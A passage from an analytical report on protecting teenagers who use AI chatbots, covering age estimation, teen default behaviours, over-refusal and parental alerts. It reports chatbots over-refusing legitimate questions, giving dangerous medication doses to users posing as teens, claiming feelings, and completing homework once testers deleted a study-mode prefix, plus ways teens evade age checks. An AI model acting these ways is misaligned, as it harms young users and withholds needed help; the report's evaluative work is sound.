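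The best algorithms have improved. In NIST's first round, in 2024, error rates at Challenge-25 on office photos ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, and the gaps between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest entries (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). These rates are probably for 17-year-olds, because the 2024 figures match NIST's results for that age. The gain since August 2025 is within the margin of error. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that rankings still changed in September with the ages tested, the demographic mix, the image resolution and the threshold, so a company can't simply buy the top-ranked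 algorithm.

Averages also hide differences between groups of minors. Among 17-year-olds born in East Africa, Yoti's latest algorithm wrongly accepted 11% of girls and about 1% of boys, and Regula's accepted 7% of girls and 0.3% of boys. The algorithms mostly made this error more often with girls, so a service that relied on them would leave more girls than boys without its teenage protections.

Home selfies will probably produce worse results than NIST's office photos. In the 2024 round, the best error rate on border webcam shots was 13%, almost three times the best rate on office photos, and a selfie taken in a dark bedroom is more like a border shot than an office photo. NIST also didn't test disguises, make-up or live sessions that allow retries. In one of its short videos, age estimates for one man rose and fell as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore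 thick-rimmed glasses. If an algorithm accepted 2% of 17-year-olds per photo and attempts were independent, five attempts would get about 10% of them through. Attempts with the same face aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a service should still limit retries.

Some people get past selfie checks without using their own face. Proton, which sells a rival chatbot, says teenagers have found creative ways around the age checks on Discord, a chat service. In 2025, British users passed Discord's selfie check by pointing the camera at a video game character. Live selfie checks can ask users to turn their head or open their mouth to prevent this, but the game let players make the character do the same. Having an older brother take the check works just as well.

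Estimating age from faces is even less useful for telling teenagers of different ages apart. In NIST's 2024 test of 13- to 16-year-olds, the average error ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years. California's age bands for minors over 12 are two and three years wide, so software with those errors would often put a student in the wrong band.

### Documents and payment cards

A passport or driving licence gives the actual birth date, and a selfie that matches its photo shows that it belongs to the person applying. The user discloses her name, face and birth date, and often an address. OpenAI lets users cover the document's number.

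A student can get past a document check with a forged licence, or with her sister's if the software accepts the resemblance. Document checks also wrongly block adults who have no current photo document, who are more often poor, old or recently arrived in the country, and people who no longer look like their photo. They do little to confirm that someone is 15, since many teenagers have no photo document. NIST's figures don't cover document checks, and OpenAI has published no error rates for those done by Persona.

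A payment card is weaker evidence of age. Some banks issue certain cards only to adults, but a parent's card is often already saved on the family computer, where a child can use it.

### Age signals from a device

An age signal reveals little about the user, since the app receives only an age band, but it is only as accurate as the information entered when an adult set up the device. If a father enters his daughter's real birth date, every app on her phone can learn her age band without asking her for a selfie. But if he sets up the phone in his own name because it is quicker, every app may treat her as an adult without her having to lie about her age.

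The age signal describes the device's main user, so it fails when people share the device. The service would take a 15-year-old on her mother's laptop for an adult, and a mother on her son's tablet for a child. Device makers have published no figures on how many parents enter the correct birth date.

### A parent's confirmation

A parent usually knows a child's exact age, which software can't determine, but it is hard to verify that the person confirming it is a parent. For under-13s, the FTC's privacy rule accepts proofs such as a card payment, a video call with trained staff or a check of the adult's identity document. These show that an adult took part, but an adult cousin could pass them too. An email alone is weaker evidence, because a child can open a second account in two minutes.

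Asking a parent to confirm a child's age requires data about both of them, and it doesn't work for children whose parents are absent, unwilling or unable to follow the instructions. It can also be dangerous for a teenager who asks the chatbot about violence at home, if confirming her age means telling her father which service she uses.

A company should require stronger proof that a user is an adult than that a user is a minor, because the first claim removes protections and the second adds them. An adult who is wrongly reported as a minor only has to appeal once. OpenAI could therefore let parents report that an account in the adult version belongs to their 14-year-old, which they can't currently do, and then ask the account holder for proof of age. Some people would abuse this to annoy a former partner, so the company would need to limit repeat reports.

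### Proofs that reveal only an age band

Cryptography can let a chatbot company check that a user is over 18 without learning her name or birthday. An organisation that already knows her birth date, such as a government office or a bank, puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When the chatbot asks whether she is over 18, the phone computes a proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature and a birth date at least 18 years ago. The company checks the proof against the issuer's public key, a published code that lets anyone test the signature. In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't learn which service she was using. In July 2025 the European Commission published a blueprint for an app of this type.

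The user still has to show somebody a document once, so the method doesn't help people without documents, and it doesn't help people without a recent phone either. A student can evade the check by borrowing an unlocked phone. Anonymity also makes sharing harder to catch, because a company that can't link two proofs to one person can't see that forty teenagers are using the same credential. Issuers can reduce sharing by tying the credential to one device and limiting how many proofs it produces.

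No chatbot company has used this method long enough to produce error rates. Such rates would mostly measure sharing, since the mathematics itself doesn't introduce errors about age.

### A million accounts

OpenAI's age prediction misses 12% of minors. On a service with 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of them held by minors, it would miss 12,000 of the 100,000 minors. If it also mistook 5% of the adults for minors, it would wrongly flag 45,000 people. The 5% is a guess, because the real rate is unknown.

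In an example with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, the service correctly identifies 88,000 minors, treats the other 12,000 as adults, and wrongly flags 45,000 adults as minors. About 66% of the 133,000 flagged accounts therefore belong to minors. These results would change considerably under other assumptions.

| Minors among accounts | Adults wrongly flagged | Missed minors | Wrongly flagged adults | Flagged accounts that belong to minors |
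|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 66% |
| 10% | 1% | 12,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10% | 15% | 12,000 | 135,000 | 39% |
| 2% | 5% | 2,400 | 49,000 | 26% |

Common Sense Media reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the first row would have to be multiplied by a thousand. If the proportions held, OpenAI would be treating 12 million minors as adults and 45 million adults as minors.

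The appeal helps older adults much more than those just over 18. OpenAI's help page doesn't say how accurate Persona's selfie check is or which age threshold it uses, but suppose it matched Idemia's results at a threshold of 25. If the 45,000 flagged adults were spread evenly between 18 and 71, about 6,300 would fail the selfie check and need a document. If they were all between 18 and 20, about 42,000 would. The second case is probably closer, because a 19-year-old who writes essays at midnight both behaves and looks like a 17-year-old. A first-year student will therefore usually need to upload a document such as a passport.

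The same appeal would let some minors out of the teenage version. If all 88,000 correctly flagged minors were 17 and each tried one selfie, about 1,700 would pass as adults. Probably few would try, unless the teenage version blocked something they wanted.

### What age checks cost in privacy

Age prediction doesn't require users to submit anything, so its privacy drawbacks are easy to overlook. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticizes the system for analysing how people use ChatGPT and gathering ever more data, which can also be used to improve the model. OpenAI already holds the conversations, so prediction mainly puts existing data to a new use. But users can stop OpenAI from inferring their age only by proving it to Persona, and some accounts don't have that option.

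A selfie or document can do more harm if something goes wrong. OpenAI says that it never receives either, that Persona deletes them within seven days, and that OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age instead. In January, TechRadar had described the result as a simple yes or no. A yes would be enough to unlock the adult version, and OpenAI could reduce the potential harm by asking only for that.

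Deletion matters because these files do leak, and people can't change a stolen birth date or face. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had got into a customer service contractor's systems and might have taken pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor handled appeals from users whose age was in dispute. Persona plays a similar role for OpenAI, and the people who send it documents are mostly adults whom the software mistook for minors. If the seven-day limit works as described, a thief would find a week's uploads rather than several years' worth.

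Fear of a leak also changes what people do. TechRadar quotes one user who would cancel a subscription and delete the account if asked for a selfie. Proton worries that age checks will become a normal condition of using any chatbot, so that people of every age have to hand over more personal information. Proton sells privacy products, but the worry is reasonable. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and some will ask less if they think the company can link their questions to their passport.

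### People who never sign in

Most of these methods need an account. When someone uses a chatbot's website without signing in, the service has no history from which to predict age and no stored birth date, and the browser may not pass on the device's age signal. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested the product, reports that outsiders don't know how OpenAI's detection handles teenagers who are signed out or have given a false age.

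It makes more sense for a company to apply its teenage content limits to every signed-out visitor than to end signed-out use or demand a face scan or identity document from everyone. Both alternatives would remove the most private way to use a chatbot, and the second would make adults pass an identity check to ask for a recipe. The company needs no data to apply the limits, and adults lose little because they can sign in. Signed-out sessions also usually have fewer features, so there is less to restrict.

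### Sorting users or protecting everyone

OpenAI gives users the adult version unless there is a sign that they are minors. A company could instead start every account in the protected version and lift the limits only for users who show that they are adults. California's law accepts either approach, while New York's requires the second for its barred features.

Among the million accounts, sorting by predicted age leaves 12,000 minors in the adult version. Suppose instead that everyone starts in the protected version, half the adults ask to leave it, and the service uses a selfie check as good as Idemia's, with the threshold set at an estimated age of 25. Even if all 100,000 minors were 17 and each tried once, the software would accept about 1,900 of them. Fewer would try, though some who did would use an older person's face.

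The adults would provide 450,000 selfies, ten times as many as if every wrongly flagged adult appealed under sorting. At least 63,000 of them would then need a document or other proof, and more if the users were young. The other 450,000 adults would stay in the version designed for teenagers, either because they didn't mind it or because they refused to be checked. Protecting everyone catches far more minors than sorting, but it also collects far more of the data that thieves want. Proofs that reveal only an age band would reduce this problem, because the companies each chatbot hires would no longer accumulate selfies and documents. Until such proofs are common, the case for protecting everyone depends on how much adults would miss in the teenage version.

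### Which features justify a strong check?

A company doesn't have to put every feature behind the same age check. For each feature, it can consider how much harm a minor could suffer if the check misses them, and how much an adult loses if the feature stays off until they prove their age.

Some protections, such as showing helplines and not claiming to be human, do not burden adults and need no age check. Making them depend on age prediction would deny them to minors misclassified as adults, for no benefit.

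Homework guidance and limits on hours require some idea of a user's age, because adults would object to them, but a prediction is good enough. A missed 16-year-old gets the solved equation, which she could also get from another chatbot, and a wrongly flagged adult can press a button to see the answer. Asking either of them for a passport would burden them more than the mistake. Instructions telling the model that it is talking to a teenager can also rely on a prediction, even one that errs towards flagging adults. They greatly reduced unsafe replies in the SAFE-Teen tests, and would mainly make the model somewhat more cautious with an adult.

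Mistaking a minor for an adult matters more for sexual content and romantic roleplay than for homework settings. With homework settings, the 12% error rate leaves 12,000 minors with what every user has now. If OpenAI released its erotic mode based on the same prediction, the error would give 12,000 minors something new that the company considers unfit for them. Adults can do without the feature or decide that it is worth an age check. As Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* argues, judging that someone is probably an adult is not the same as knowing it, and the difference matters for this kind of feature.

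Proof of age should unlock only the feature that requires it. At present, an adult who verifies her age leaves the whole teenage version, and so does a teenager who fools the selfie check. If proof unlocked one feature at a time, a 16-year-old who passed the check with her brother's face could keep the other teenage protections on her account.

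## What should a teenager's chatbot do by default?

Once a company classifies an account as a teenager's, correctly or not, it must choose how the chatbot behaves if nobody changes the settings. Subject defaults cover how it handles self-harm, sex, drugs, violence and eating disorders. Relationship defaults cover whether it flirts, flatters, claims to have feelings or encourages a student to depend on it. Use defaults cover memory, notifications and hours. All three can apply in one evening of homework, for example when the chatbot explains contraception for a biology worksheet, praises the student's answer, and stops when she reaches a daily limit.

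### OpenAI's rules for users under 18

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it tightened them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them like adults, and set clear expectations.

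Under the principles, the model should take extra care with self-harm, graphic content, dangerous activities and substances, body image, eating disorders, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. These topics aren't banned, but OpenAI wants the model to offer safer alternatives and steer teenagers towards people they trust. Roleplay has firmer limits. According to CDO Magazine, the model should avoid immersive romantic roleplay with minors, as well as first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic.

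The 2026 changes are mostly about the model's relationship with young users. Under the new wording, which Common Sense Media quotes, the model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, claim consciousness, or imply that it has a body. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also barred terms of endearment. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model shouldn't call itself a friend either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

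A student should not be able to argue her way out of these rules, because the Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. In the December 2025 version, which CSDN reproduces, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, instructions from outside developers, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate character gets swearing. But a system message can switch on the under-18 principles, and a user's request ranks below that. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and in the SAFE-Teen tests, simulated teenagers sometimes got chatbots to comply by persisting.

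Google's filters for signed-in minors serve a similar purpose. The companies differ more on memory. Microsoft leaves personalisation off for young people by default, while Common Sense Media found memory on by default in its teenage ChatGPT accounts.

### Three pieces of homework

Teachers regularly set work on the subjects that safety filters look for, so schoolwork is a good test of subject defaults.

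A student writing a history essay on the 1994 genocide in Rwanda needs to know that radio stations urged people to kill, that neighbours killed neighbours, often with machetes, and that hundreds of thousands of people died in about a hundred days. She may also need to quote propaganda to analyse it, but she does not need the chatbot to describe wounds at length. A filter that reacted to violent words would flag most of her essay.

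ChatGPT's teenage version has a "Reduce sensitive content" setting that teenagers cannot turn off, so what they see depends on what OpenAI's filters treat as graphic. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns that developers who struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules can end up filtering too broadly. A sensible default would describe killings plainly and leave out gore. Survivors' testimony is harder, because it is often graphic and good teachers assign it. The chatbot could summarise a testimony and point the student to the published version.

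Any chatbot for teenagers should be able to discuss why Romeo kills himself and how much the adults around him are to blame. But a student with a part in the school production might also ask it to read the other lines while she rehearses. OpenAI's limits on roleplay apply even when a prompt is fictional, historical or educational, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. Read literally, they would rule out the balcony scene, which is first-person romance, and the tomb scene, which is first-person violence.

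OpenAI's ban on romantic roleplay with teenagers seems too strict when it covers published texts. The danger in such roleplay is that the chatbot improvises a lover's replies to whatever the teenager types, which it can't do while reading Shakespeare's lines. OpenAI could exempt published texts and lose very little protection. If a teenager is writing her own play about suicide, the chatbot can help with motives, dialogue and the grief of the people left behind without describing a method. If the character's life starts to resemble her own, it should ask how she is.

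A chatbot should not answer every request a teenager labels as homework. Common Sense Media's testers played, among other characters, a 13-year-old who asked for help harming herself, then presented the same request as a school project, and then as a question about cooking. A company can handle most such cases by having the chatbot discuss the subject with every student but give none of them the method. An essay on genocide or a scene with a suicide never needs instructions for hurting anyone, and a student can learn how an overdose damages the liver without learning the dose. Mock and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT gave dangerous medication doses to users posing as teenagers.

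The contraception question should be the easiest of the three, because the answer isn't sexually explicit. The combined pill works mainly by stopping the ovaries from releasing an egg, and it also thickens the mucus at the neck of the womb. The conversation gets harder if she then asks what happens when someone misses two pills. She might be asking for herself, in which case a delay could do harm, because emergency contraception works only for a few days. A useful chatbot would tell her to check the leaflet, use condoms in the meantime and speak to a pharmacist or clinic that day.

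OpenAI's Model Spec supports answering her, because it commits the company to giving people in general "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". If OpenAI puts teenagers' safety first, it has at least as much reason to answer a 15-year-old as an adult.

### Refusing, answering with care and rewriting

A chatbot can refuse a sensitive question or answer it carefully from the start. A company can also let the model respond as usual, check the response, and have a model rewrite it if something is wrong. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Virginia Tech study, tested rewriting and counted refusals among the responses that could need it.

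Suppose a student doing health homework asks how nicotine affects the brain, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss nicotine. CR4T first sorts her question into one of five subjects: sex and boundaries, abusive language, self-harm and distress, risky or illegal behaviour, and substance use. It then checks the chatbot's reply with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and with a separate test for refusals. An acceptable reply goes straight to the student. The refusal goes to a language model, which rewrites it under the rules for substance use. The new reply must leave out advice on getting, using or hiding the substance, and include health information without judging her.

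An and colleagues sent 513 prompts to each of four open models and got 2,052 replies. Of these, 237 were refusals, and Llama Guard classified only 25 as unsafe. The team compared rewriting only the replies that failed a check with rewriting every reply.

| Treatment | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| Rewriting every reply | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Rewriting only unsafe replies and refusals | 0.4% | 3.8% |

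Rewriting everything did worse on both measures. It raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 17% to 25%, probably because a model that cautious will sometimes refuse the rewriting task too. Even selective rewriting repaired only 31 of Llama's 91 failed replies, compared with 95 of 99 for Qwen 2.5. Two other AI models graded the replies from 1 to 5 before and after the repair, and the average for useful information rose from 3.54 to 3.93. Replies about self-harm and distress improved the most, from 3.31 to 3.95, but there were only 29 of them.

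These results support rewriting selectively. They are weaker evidence that doing so helps teenagers, because no teenagers took part and the two AI graders agreed only moderately. An and colleagues also report that replies that were already acceptable did not become less useful, as expected, since CR4T leaves those alone. The classifier that sorts questions by subject was right about 85% of the time, so roughly one question in seven would get the wrong rules.

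Answering carefully from the start looks like the better default, with rewriting as a fallback. Of the 513 replies from GPT-OSS-20B, the newest of the four models, only two counted as refusals and four as unsafe. The model may have learned to give careful answers in one step, although the refusal test could have missed some polite evasions.

Researchers also disagree about what a careful answer sounds like. Under CR4T's rules, the model should acknowledge a distressed teenager's feelings and then guide her towards help. *SaplingGuard* (2026), another system for protecting adolescents, gives its top score to replies that reject a harmful premise without expressing any "understanding" of it. Suppose a student writes that she has skipped meals all day to revise. A chatbot following CR4T's rules would recognise that she is frightened about the exam before suggesting dinner, while one tuned to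 *SaplingGuard*'s standard would go straight to why she should eat. A reply could satisfy both by accepting her fear and rejecting the plan, but a grader who penalises any sympathy would mark it down, and a company that trained on such grades could end up with a chatbot that lectures.

### What a teenager loses when the chatbot won't answer

The CR4T figures are a poor measure of over-refusal, which means refusing questions that deserve an answer. An and colleagues took most of their prompts from benchmarks such as MinorBench, a set of questions meant to be refused. Only 20 of the 513 prompts were ordinary requests, such as help with schoolwork. Some of the 237 refusals were probably right, and the study can't show how often a chatbot refuses to help a student with a biology worksheet.

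*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared how models respond to simulated teenagers and simulated adults. Models did better with the teenagers on average, but when giving them information, they were 6.7 percentage points less likely to acknowledge legitimate trade-offs or ask about the user's circumstances. They were also 26.7 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try alone, which is what a student doing homework needs most. A teenager can therefore get a safe answer that is less helpful than the one an adult would get. She would not know, and counting refusals would not detect the difference.

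Web filters offer an older comparison. In a 2002 study in the medical journal JAMA, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested seven products that blocked pornography in schools, libraries and homes. At the mildest settings, the filters blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. At the strictest, they blocked only slightly more pornography, 91%, but 24% of health sites. Even the mildest settings blocked about a tenth of the health sites found by some searches on sexuality, with terms such as "condoms" or "gay". Language models judge context far better than those filters did, so these percentages won't apply to chatbots, but companies face the same trade-off whenever they change how strict a chatbot is.

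Some teenagers are harmed more than others when a chatbot doesn't answer their questions. A teenager who wonders whether she is gay, or who needs to know about a sexually transmitted infection, may have nobody at home she can safely ask. "Talk to a trusted adult" is often good advice, but it may not help her, especially if she assumes the adult has to be a parent. The chatbot should answer her question first and then suggest sources of help outside the family, such as a school nurse, a clinic or a helpline.

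In its General Comment No. 25 (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the children's rights convention, said that content controls and school filters should not restrict children's access to information and should serve only to keep harmful material from reaching them. The committee also wants states to protect children from harmful content, so it does not oppose restricting some subjects by default. Its comments are not binding, and the United States has never ratified the convention. Still, its position implies that a company should have to justify each thing it withholds. A company could publish two error rates for its teenage version, one for unsafe replies and one for refusals of questions that a school nurse or teacher would answer.

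### How friendly should it be?

Rules against claiming feelings take almost nothing away from a student, because no homework requires the chatbot to have any. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, models claimed personal thoughts or feelings about the user 10 points more often with simulated teenagers than with adults. They also presented themselves as uniquely understanding or undermined the user's other relationships 6.7 points more often. Instructions can reduce this behavior, and in SAFE-Teen they greatly reduced failures on emotional dependence. But Common Sense Media found that even after the 2026 rules, ChatGPT still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it like a person.

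Part of the reason may be that OpenAI restricts what the chatbot says about itself more tightly than how it sounds. The Youth AI Safety Institute noted in August that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. A teenager may become attached to a warm chatbot even if it never claims to care about her.

Removing the warmth altogether would be a mistake. OpenAI wants its model to treat teenagers with "warmth and respect", according to Briefly's *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage*, and a student who admits that she is failing maths should not get a cold reply. A workable rule would allow kind replies such as "That sounds like a hard week" but rule out ones such as "I missed you", which suggest that the chatbot has a stake in her coming back. The company could let teenagers choose colours and voices but fix the warmth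 setting at a moderate level.

Companies have written more rules about the subjects a chatbot may discuss than about its relationship with a teenager, and subject rules are easier to write. OpenAI's March 2026 policies for outside developers cover violence, sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, age-restricted goods, and romantic or violent roleplay. Only the roleplay policy comes close to addressing the relationship between the teenager and the chatbot. Mathilde Cerioli of everyone.AI, one of the groups that advised OpenAI, called content policies an important first step, and her organisation has since written a policy on exclusivity and over-reliance.

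### Would New York's law catch a good tutor?

From January, New York will bar chatbots from flattering minors, giving them personal opinions, or claiming or implying that they are authority figures. The Business Council, the state's business lobby, opposed the May version of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), warning that the ban on opinions would apply to a tutoring chatbot that tells a student, "I think you did a great job on that answer." It also objected that the bill had no exemption for education and argued that students from poorer families, who use AI in place of private tutors, would lose most. Surveys show that poorer students do more of their schoolwork with chatbots.

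The lobby is probably right about that sentence and wrong about how much a tutor would lose. "You multiplied both terms by 3, which is where most people slip" is neither an opinion nor flattery, and it teaches more than "great job" does. Even a strict reading of the law allows praise that names what the student got right. It forbids praise of the student herself ("you're so talented"), which can also do harm if it persuades her that a weak essay is finished. California's rule draws the line in a better place, at praise out of proportion to the context.

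The "authority figure" rule is harder to work around. A chatbot that told a student it was a doctor so that she would trust its advice on medication would deserve the penalty. But a student preparing for a French oral exam may ask the chatbot to play a stern examiner, knowing that it isn't one. New York's wording does not clearly separate the two cases. England's standards for school chatbots allow bounded role-play for language practice, and New York's attorney general could adopt a similar exception for roles that the student requests for study and can end at any time. Without one, a cautious company may switch off practice interviews and mock orals for every minor in the state, which would deprive students of useful practice and do little to protect them.

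### Memory and exam revision

Persistent memory helps somewhat with revision. Over three weeks of chemistry revision, a chatbot with memory can recall that a student confuses moles with grams and set her extra questions on it. Without memory, she can paste a list of her weak points into each new conversation, which takes a minute, but she has to remember to keep the list. Losing access to saved conversations, as California's law may require for students under 16, would be a bigger problem, because students would have to copy out their notes before closing the window.

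The case against memory is about personal conversations. A chatbot that refers back to a student's break-up or her quarrels at home will feel more like a confidant, and the Raine family's lawyers say memory was one of the features that made ChatGPT hard for the family's son to leave. The company can address both concerns by treating study information and personal information differently. It could keep a study record, such as "finished topics 1 to 4, still confuses moles and grams", which the student can read and delete, and by default store nothing about her health, family or feelings beyond what a safety system needs.

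California's exception for educational settings may not cover a list of a student's mistakes, and New York's rule on personal information might bar such a list. Some facts will be both educational and personal, however a rule separates the two. "Panics before tests" is useful to a tutor but is also about the student's health. The chatbot should leave such facts out of the study record, because the student can easily mention them again but may find it harder to learn what the company has kept.

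A homework helper has no reason to send a student notifications, apart from reminders she has set herself. California's default against notifications is right, and other companies could adopt it everywhere at almost no cost.

### Two hours a day

California's default limits of an hour a session and two hours a day could hamper revision, especially for the most conscientious students. A student who worked through 30 equations in a guided mode, spending five minutes on each, would need two and a half hours, while one who asked for the answers and copied them out would finish in ten minutes. The limits also apply whatever the chatbot is used for, so an hour spent chatting about football in the afternoon leaves only one hour that day for revision.

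There are still good arguments for a limit. A cap might have interrupted Adam Raine's long hours on ChatGPT, or at least alerted somebody to them, and most teenagers will rarely reach two hours. But there is little evidence that long use itself causes harm, and none of the learning trials tested a daily limit. The law's cap also applies to each company separately, so a student who runs out of time on ChatGPT can open Gemini.

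OpenAI relies on softer measures. It offers quiet hours, and The Next Web reports that break reminders will appear more often for teenagers and will stress that nobody has to answer the chatbot straight away. Its Study Hours are easy to bypass because they work by adding "@study" to the start of the teenager's messages. Common Sense Media's testers deleted that prefix once per chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Study Mode now also shows a pop-up with the option "Show me the answer". That button is a reasonable compromise on an ordinary evening, because a student who is stuck may need one worked solution, but it is harder to defend during hours that a parent has set aside for study.

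A better time limit would exempt guided study as long as the conversation stays on the subject. It would also allow extensions in exam periods, even if no parent has linked an account. Students would sometimes abuse the exemption by chatting in the guided mode, but that would be dull because the chatbot would keep steering them back to their schoolwork. The guided mode would have to stop steering if a student wrote something worrying.

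### Do 13 and 17 need the same rules?

OpenAI applies one set of principles to users aged 13 to 17. When the company published them, the American Psychological Association, which had reviewed a draft, urged developers "to take a more protective approach for younger users". A 13-year-old may be in her first year of secondary school, while a 17-year-old may be choosing a university and will lose the teenage protections within months. Going from strict limits to none on her 18th birthday gives her no practice in managing her own use.

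Some defaults should be the same at every age. Even for a 17-year-old, a chatbot should not describe methods of self-harm, play a romantic partner or claim to love the user. Age should matter more for default limits on use, because older students have more to lose from a limit and are better able to set their own.

| Default | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of self-harm; sexual or romantic roleplay | Withheld | Withheld |
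| Claims of feelings or friendship | None | None |
| Facts about sexual health | Answered, with a question about safety if she seems to be asking for herself | Answered, with where to get care |
| Memory | Study record only; a parent can allow more | Study record only; the student can allow more |
| Daily time limit | A parent can extend it | The student can extend it for study |

The row on sexual health needs the most care. Both students should learn how the pill works, and both need the same medical answer if they ask what to do after missing two of their own pills. But somebody may be abusing the 13-year-old, so the chatbot should also gently ask whether she is safe. In England, where the age of consent is 16, the 17-year-old is probably describing an ordinary part of her life, and a chatbot that treats her as a victim may lose her trust when she needs practical advice.

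With two age bands, the company has to know which one a student is in, and face-based age estimates can't reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. A birth date the student types in, or the age band from her device, would be good enough. A 14-year-old who lies to get the older settings gains control over the chatbot's memory and her hours of use but keeps every protection against sexual roleplay and self-harm content. If the company has predicted only that a user is under 18, it should start her on the younger settings and let her state her age.

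## When should a chatbot alert someone else?

When a chatbot asks a worried student whether she is safe, she may give an answer that it can't deal with alone. The company then has to decide whether to alert someone else, such as a counsellor, a parent or the police. They can do things a chatbot can't, but alerting them may reveal something the student wanted to keep private.

### Who learns what

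| Step | Who learns something new | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and listen | Nobody outside the chat | Nothing |
| Show a helpline | Nobody, unless she calls | Nothing |
| Connect her directly | A crisis counsellor | What she chooses to tell them |
| Human review | A reviewer working for the company | The flagged messages and the conversation around them |
| Alert a linked parent | One parent | That there is a concern, and roughly what kind |
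| Contact emergency services | Police or an ambulance crew | Who she is, and why the company is worried |

Asking questions and showing a helpline do little harm even when they are unnecessary. Questions also make any later step more accurate. If the 15-year-old who sees no point in going to school explains that she has a maths test on Monday, nobody else needs to know. If she says she has been thinking about dying, a reviewer has something clear to act on. Chatbots often handled hints like hers badly when Mock and colleagues tested them, so better questions may be the most useful improvement a company can make.

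With a direct connection, the student taps a button and reaches a counsellor by phone or text. The counsellor knows nothing about the chat, so the student has to explain everything again. The company could offer to send the counsellor a short summary if the student agrees.

At OpenAI, a human reviewer reads a user's messages before the company alerts parents about self-harm or calls the police about a threat. The company says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time, and have limited access to users' information. Teenagers who think they are typing to a machine may not expect a stranger to read their messages or OpenAI to contact their parents or the police.

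### OpenAI's alerts to parents

OpenAI launched its parental alerts in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. According to the launch announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager with a linked account might be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and argued that this was better than staying silent.

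The company has since added two reasons for an alert. In July 2026, it began telling linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence. It says it does not intend these notices to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger. In August, it added alerts about disordered eating.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the current limits:

- A teenager can link to only one parent at a time.
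- Either of them can end the link, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.
- The alert gives a brief description of the concern and never includes the conversation.
- Alerts about eating work only in ordinary chats, not in ChatGPT's Work and Codex tools.
- The system is not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

A mother who gets an alert therefore knows that reviewers were worried about self-harm, but not whether her daughter wrote about a plan for tonight or a bad week in March. This protects the daughter's privacy but leaves the mother to judge how urgent the problem is. The alert may also come late. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported at the launch that OpenAI expected notifications to reach parents hours after the conversation. If a student writes something alarming at 10:40 p.m., her parents could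 be asleep when the message arrives.

OpenAI's wording suggests a lower threshold for eating than for self-harm. Reviewers must identify a "serious self-harm concern", but for eating they need only find behaviours that "may be associated with disordered eating" and could signal a health concern. A lower threshold makes some sense because eating disorders develop over months, so an alert doesn't have to be fast to be useful, and a parent can see what happens at meals. But many teenagers diet, count calories for a sport or write about nutrition for school, and a parent who comments on her daughter's weight may be part of the problem. OpenAI says it limits what it shares in these alerts. Because speed matters less here, reviewers could also wait for a pattern over several conversations before contacting anyone.

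Adults have more control over alerts than teenagers do. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult choose one person for OpenAI to notify about a serious risk of suicide. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then aim to decide in under an hour whether to send the alert. On its page for parents, OpenAI promises teenagers neither the warning nor the one-hour target. Younger users arguably need more protection and less choice, but that is no reason to deny them a warning or a quick review.

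Other companies stop short of alerting someone else. Anthropic, which doesn't admit minors, relies on its helpline banner and has no linked parents to alert. In the same month that OpenAI launched its alerts, Meta announced that its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm with teenagers and direct them to expert help (Claims Journal, 2025). That avoids harmful replies, but a chatbot that won't discuss self-harm can't ask whether a teenager is in danger now.

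### Threats to other people

OpenAI's rules differ when the danger is to someone else. When software flags a conversation, a reviewer can dismiss it, ban the account or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police.

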